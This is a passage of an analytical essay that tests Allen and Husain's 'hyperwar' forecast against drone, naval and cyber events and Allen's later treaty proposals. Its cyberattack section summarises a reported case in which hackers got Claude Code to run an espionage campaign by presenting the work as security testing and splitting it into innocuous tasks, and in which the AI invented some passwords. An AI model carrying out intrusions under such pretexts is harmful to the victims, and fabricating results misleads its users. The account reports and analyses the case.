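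In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022), James Johnson objects that a faster loop is not necessarily better. Boyd gave the most weight to orientation, the step in which commanders use their experience and culture to make sense of what they see. If enemy ships leave port, for example, software can count them and project their course, but whether they are fleeing, exercising or preparing to attack depends on what the enemy intends. Johnson argues that automation helps when information is good and events are fairly predictable, but does worse when data is sparse or the enemy has tampered with it, as often happens in war.

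The usual reply, set out in an essay in The Cipher Brief, is that an enemy may let machines run the whole decision loop, and a side that waits for a human will then be too slow. The essay applies this argument only to decisions where the difference in speed between attack and defence is decisive, and favours human judgement for most others.

With that limit, the two positions mostly fit together. A ship's crew has seconds to stop an incoming missile, and the missile's purpose is rarely in doubt. The school in Minab had stood in the same place for years, so another hour of checking would have put the United States at almost no disadvantage. There are hard cases in between. O'Connor (2026) recalls in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, and that investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed sailors.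 That supports Allen and Husain's point about human limits, but a machine that misidentified the airliner would have fired sooner.

The Iran war also bears on claim 8, that the more autonomous side wins decisively. Unlike either side in Ukraine, the United States clearly led its enemy in military AI. Yet O'Connor reported that Iran was still striking US forces and oil tankers nearly nine months into the war. By July Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. This is further evidence that hitting targets faster does not by itself win a war, though it is not a clean test of autonomy because Maven supports human decisions.

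### Warships under attack

Part of claim 2 was true decades before Allen and Husain made it. The US Navy has used the Phalanx, its automatic close-in gun, since 1980. In January 2024, Yemen's Houthi movement fired a cruise missile that came within about a mile of the destroyer USS *Gravely* before the ship's Phalanx shot it down.

Real attacks on warships have only partly resembled the article's two scenes. Ukraine sank the Russian cruiser *Moskva* with anti-ship missiles in April 2022 and the corvette *Ivanovets* with a group of explosive boats in February 2024. The second attack looks more like the article's swarm, but people steered the boats by remote control. War on the Rocks' *The Calm Before the Swarm* (2024) described long-range anti-ship missiles as still the dominant weapon at sea. The article set a swarm attack that cripples a US destroyer in January 2018, which did not happen,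 and the battle of the *Infinity* in May 2027, which is almost six months away.

US exercises have moved towards the article's vision, though some commentary exaggerates how far. Small Wars Journal's *Drone Swarm vs. US Navy Frigate* (2026) called the USS *Simpson*, a retired frigate, the first US warship sunk by an "autonomous swarm". That post relies on Defense One's *The Navy used drones to sink a retired warship* (2026), whose details do not support the description. In late September 2025, the USS *Cooperstown* launched four aerial drones and one uncrewed boat, which made three strikes and helped to sink the frigate, which could not dodge or shoot back. Staff ashore did most of the coordinating, and nothing in the account suggests that the drones coordinated with one another. The Navy also paused most drone flights for several days over suspected interference with communications.

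In July 2026 the Navy used two explosive boats against another retired ship, the USS *Peleliu*. Naval News' *U.S. Navy Deploys Ukraine-Style Kamikaze Sea Drones During Pacific SINKEX* (2026) describes the boats as Navy-piloted, and missiles had hit the ship before the boats arrived. Naval News also reports that US forces used drone boats in combat, against a laid-up Iranian submarine. The boats are useful new weapons, but these attacks are weak evidence of machine-speed battle between ships.

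### Cyberattacks run by AI

Cyberattack has come closer to the forecast. In the 2017 interview with Fifth Domain that C4ISRNET carried, Husain expected machines to be able to start and control the opening cyber salvo of a major war.

The best-documented state-linked operation of this kind was espionage. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes hackers who used the company's Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic judged with high confidence that they were a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers told Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing and split the attack into harmless-looking tasks. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data.

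Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decision points in each campaign. At its peak the AI made thousands of requests, often several a second. It also made up some passwords and presented public information as secret, so the hackers could not simply trust its results. This account comes from Anthropic, whose product the hackers used.

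Nobody has publicly documented an operation that joins such an intrusion to a physical swarm. The nearest precedent is probably Russia's hack of the Viasat satellite network in February 2022, which disrupted communications starting about an hour before its troops invaded Ukraine. But people planned both the hack and the invasion, and there is no sign that software coordinated them. Governments keep their cyber operations secret, so the lack of a known case is weaker evidence here than it would be for a battle at sea.

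### How Husain scored the forecast

In *AI is Shaping the Future of War*, Husain (2021) wrote that most of the scenarios in the later book *Hyperwar* had "already come to pass", and gave two examples.

One scenario was an attack on oil installations by autonomous drones. In September 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit the Saudi oil plant at Abqaiq, and the country temporarily lost about half of its oil output. The attack supports Husain's view that cheap drones can threaten expensive targets. It is weak evidence for his claims about autonomy, because an oil plant does not move and a weapon can reach it by following a route loaded before launch. Husain offers no evidence that the drones at Abqaiq chose or changed their targets.

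Husain's other example was China's conversion of old J-6 and J-7 fighters into drones. He and Allen had already written in their 2018 sequel that China was converting old jets, so this was hardly a prediction. Also, a jet without a pilot can follow a preset route or be controlled by radio without making any tactical decisions itself, and Husain does not say what China's jets can do.

The same article lists Turkish TB2 drones among its signs of an autonomous future, although Husain says their pilots sit hundreds of miles away. In 2017 he and Allen had contrasted the swarms they forecast with this kind of remotely piloted aircraft. Husain's score is reasonable if the forecast was that drones would spread, but neither of his two examples shows people disappearing from the decision loop.

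### Verdicts on the three claims

| Claim | Verdict | What keeps it from scoring higher |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Tactical decisions take fractions of a second | Partly borne out | Some steps now take seconds, but whole attacks usually take much longer, and automatic ship defence is older than the forecast |
| 6. Cyber and swarm attacks are combined at machine speed | Not borne out so far | AI agents have done most of the work in a spying campaign, but no publicly known attack joins one to a swarm |
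| 7. Commanders get a near-instant picture of the whole theatre | Partly borne out | Software combines far more data far sooner, but serious errors and outdated information remain |

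## Did Allen change his mind at Brookings?

Allen mostly did not change his mind as president of the Brookings Institution. He kept to the forecast and to the case for investing in military AI, but he added a firm view, absent from the 2017 article, that people should make the final decision to attack. That view conflicts with the article's argument about speed, and he doesn't seem to have resolved the conflict.

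### From investment to treaties

In 2017 Allen and Husain wanted the United States to invest so that it could fight a hyperwar, and they gave the moral side of such a war one sentence. Allen's first long work on AI at Brookings, *How artificial intelligence is transforming the world* (West and Allen, 2018), had a similar balance. He wrote it with Darrell West, a political scientist there, and most of it deals with civilian uses such as finance and health care. On defence, they wrote that the side that decides and moves fastest "will generally prevail". They expected China and Russia to have fewer scruples about autonomous weapons, and thought that where Western countries placed "humans in the loop" would determine whether those countries could compete. Human oversight of AI was one of their nine general recommendations.

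Allen went a little further in July 2018, when Michael Miklaucic interviewed him for *PRISM*, a US National Defense University journal. In Miklaucic's *Interview with General John R. Allen, USMC (ret.)* (2018), Allen said that the human role "is and should be the subject of an enormous ethical debate". In the same answer he complained of "paltry" American investment and said that China's government was putting $150 billion into research. (That figure looks wrong. West and Allen had quoted a Chinese plan for a domestic AI industry *worth* almost $150 billion by 2030, which is a target for the size of an industry and not a research budget.)

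A month later, in their second article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Allen and Husain wrote that the benefits of a faster OODA loop "cannot be overlooked or ignored" and again called for more investment. Allen was still on SparkCognition's board.

Allen's tone was quite different at Princeton University on 2 October 2019. According to Princeton Engineering's *Avoiding dangers of AI in warfare requires responsible U.S. leadership*, he warned that "sloppy adoption of lethal technologies" made it far too easy to kill innocent people. He named three judgements a commander must make: whether an attack is necessary, who is a target and who is a bystander, and how much force is proportionate. He said AI was "nowhere near" making all three. He wanted an international agreement, which could ban the technology or permit only certain uses, and he thought a coalition of democracies could put pressure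 on states that broke the rules. His remarks added to the 2017 article, in which he and Husain had said little about machine error.

Allen and West's 2020 book *Turning Point* describes a future war as alarming as the one in "On Hyperwar", with drone swarms that overwhelm aircraft carriers and hypersonic missiles that launch automatically when satellites detect a threat. In early 2021 they drew a political conclusion from it in *It is time to negotiate global treaties on artificial intelligence*. They admitted to "struggling with the moral and ethical implications" of fully autonomous lethal weapons, and argued that governments could agree on limits much more easily before armies had built AI into their plans.

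The most important of their six proposals would have people make the "ultimate decisions" on missile launches, drone attacks and large military actions, because "good judgment and wisdom cannot be automated". A treaty with that rule would outlaw hyperwar as Allen and Husain had defined it four years earlier.

### Speed again

SMA (2021), a Pentagon research programme, hosted Allen and Husain's joint talk, *AI Will Change War* (2021), on 16 December 2021. According to the hosts' summary, Allen wanted the United States to adopt AI early and gain "the advantage of speed". He acknowledged a moral dilemma over autonomous weapons, but said that rivals were already investing heavily in them. If the United States fell behind, it would decide and adapt more slowly and hit its targets less accurately.

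He also said that American speed would force opponents to "close their OODA loop to zero, leading to a moral collapse". By "moral collapse" he probably meant a collapse of the enemy's will and cohesion, as Boyd used the word "moral". The reasoning is hard to follow, since an opponent whose loop took no time would be at least as fast as the United States. The hosts may have garbled his remark in their summary. The summary doesn't mention treaties, but they may have left out anything he said about them.

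Allen resigned as president of Brookings in June 2022. Three years later, when Ukrainian drones struck four Russian airfields in one day, he was running a technology centre at GLOBSEC, the Slovak think tank. In Ukrinform's *U.S. General*, he praised Ukraine for using AI to manage data in the cloud and direct precise fire. The news agency paraphrased him as saying that the theory of hyperwar was becoming reality. These uses of AI fit his looser definition of hyperwar, war sped up by technology, much better than the strict one.

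By March 2026 Allen was advising Microsoft. The notes for *Retired 4-star General John Allen on Iran, AI hyperwar, and Taiwan’s future* (2026), from Summation with Auren Hoffman, list as a topic why Ukraine was bringing autonomous weapons closer "faster than any defense department predicted". The wording is the host's, but it suggests Allen still thought events were moving toward what he had forecast.

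### Flash wars

The forecast gives Allen a reason to want rules, because if machines act faster than people, they can also escalate faster than people can stop them. Scharre worries that AI could change tactics until humans can't keep up with the fighting. He calls the most dangerous result a "flash war", after the flash crashes of the stock market. In the best-known crash, on 6 May 2010, trading programs reacted to one another's sales, and the Dow Jones index of US shares dropped by hundreds of points within minutes before recovering most of the loss.

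In an invented example of how this could happen in war, two navies patrol the same strait with armed drones. Each has programmed its drones to answer any attack within a second, with 50% more force. A drone misreads a radar echo and fires once. Neither navy's software has malfunctioned, but the tenth reply is about 58 times as strong as the first shot (1.5 to the power of 10), and the officers on both sides have had at most ten seconds to work out what is going on.

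A stock exchange can suspend trading because it runs the market, but nobody has that power over two navies, so they would have to agree on some kind of pause beforehand. At Princeton, Allen told a student about Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 had a few minutes to consider a warning of American missiles and decided it was a false alarm.

No publicly known war has started or escalated in this way, so the danger remains hypothetical. But it explains how someone could believe in hyperwar and also want a treaty. If speed wins battles, each side has a reason to take people out of the loop, even though both would be safer if both kept them in. If only one country keeps them in, it is at a military disadvantage, and its rival's machines can still escalate.

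### A new view or a new emphasis?

The best evidence that Allen changed his mind is what he wrote about keeping people in the loop. In April 2018 he and West treated it as a possible handicap for Western countries, but by early 2021 they wanted a treaty to require it, which is a change of substance. However, the December 2021 talk came after the treaty article, so if Allen had given up on the idea of winning by speed, he returned to it within the year.

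Allen more likely held a single view, that hyperwar was coming, so the United States should both prepare to fight it and try to limit it. He made both points in one answer in July 2018, when he was speaking without West or Husain. Even the treaty article opens with a national commission's warnings that the United States was investing too little in AI, and ends by endorsing the commission's call for action. The emphasis did change. In discussing war, the 2018 report with West stressed speed, the treaty article with West stressed restraint, and the talk with Husain later in 2021 stressed speed again.

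A country can reasonably arm while it negotiates, as the United States did throughout the Cold War, but the hard part is deciding which weapons to build in the meantime. Allen could say that AI should speed up intelligence and planning while a person still decides whether to attack. But if the 2017 article is right about speed, an army that keeps that person will lose to one that doesn't. So Allen has to accept either that speed matters less than he and Husain claimed, or that the United States should take the person out of that decision if no treaty comes. The first option seems better to me for long-range strikes, but it is much harder to accept for ship defence, where seconds matter.

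### Husain on bans

Husain had no such conflict. A month before the joint talk, he wrote that some people had told him fully autonomous systems "should (and more amusingly, could) be banned". He argued that a nuclear weapon is a large object that others can detect and monitor, while AI is a science, like physics or mathematics.

This argument is weak as it stands. Chemistry is a science too, and most countries have joined a treaty that bans chemical weapons and provides for inspections. Governments could ban a kind of weapon without restricting the science behind it.

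Husain's argument about detection is stronger. An inspector can count missiles, but may not be able to tell whether a drone's software waits for a person's approval, and an army could remove that step with an update after the inspector leaves. Experts could read the Zaporizhzhia drone's target list because Russia had not encrypted it. Some signs are easier to check, such as the lack of any means of contacting an operator. Captured weapons and leaks would also expose some cheating. Still, the "periodic site inspections" that Allen and West proposed would be much less reliable for software than for missile silos.

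### The proposals in late 2026

Governments have not turned any of the six proposals into a binding treaty on military AI.

| What Allen and West proposed | Nearest measure by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Apply human rights, accountability and civilian protection to military decisions that use AI | The existing laws of war, plus a non-binding declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023 |
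| Keep people in the loop with autonomous weapons | No international rule; states have agreed to work on an "instrument" by 2028 |
| Keep AI algorithms out of nuclear command and control | A 2024 statement by the US and Chinese presidents on human control of nuclear weapons |
| Do not steal vital commercial data or attack power grids, banks or hospitals unprovoked | Voluntary United Nations norms on cyber operations, dating from 2015 |
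| Publish more about how armies test AI weapons | Testing rules within some armed forces, but no duty to share the results |
| Check compliance through experts and site inspections | Nothing specific to autonomous weapons |

The United States and China held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Allen and West had asked for more than this; they wanted AI kept out of the whole command system. Under the 2024 statement, a president could still decide to use nuclear weapons because of a false warning from an AI system.

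American policy on autonomous weapons is also looser than the treaty they proposed in 2021. Allen had praised that policy at Princeton in 2019, calling the Pentagon's 2012 directive "remarkable" for its foresight. The directive, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Most weapons that would select and attack targets on their own need an extra review by senior officials. The exceptions include supervised defences against sudden attacks on ships and bases.

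In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to set a stricter limit by refusing to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on the right to use them for any lawful purpose and declared the company a risk to its supply chain, and Anthropic sued. A contract is a poor substitute for a treaty because it covers only one company's products, and the buyer can look for another supplier.

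The main effort to write international rules on AI weapons takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-backed treaty with 128 member countries. Support for rules was broad in 2026. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). A Peruvian ambassador proposed 30 days of negotiations over two years to produce a draft treaty by 2028.

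But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the text shrank during the November conference in Geneva. Delegates first planned to negotiate a binding protocol. By 2 a.m. on the last day, they were discussing a plan to "negotiate" an "instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to those words, and an hour and a half later the delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and deleted the prohibitions. Løvold's publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also reported a softened agreement with no commitment to binding rules. According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), the eventual rules could be optional.

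Allen and West had insisted that China and Russia take part, because otherwise democracies would restrain themselves while their adversaries did not. In Geneva, Russia took part and used its veto. Allen had also counted on American leadership, but Løvold reports that the United States helped weaken the text.

Countries that want a ban could write one without the major military powers, as they did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997. Allen and West cited landmines as a precedent for their treaties, but the United States, Russia and China never joined that ban. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia, moved to leave it so that they could use mines to defend themselves.
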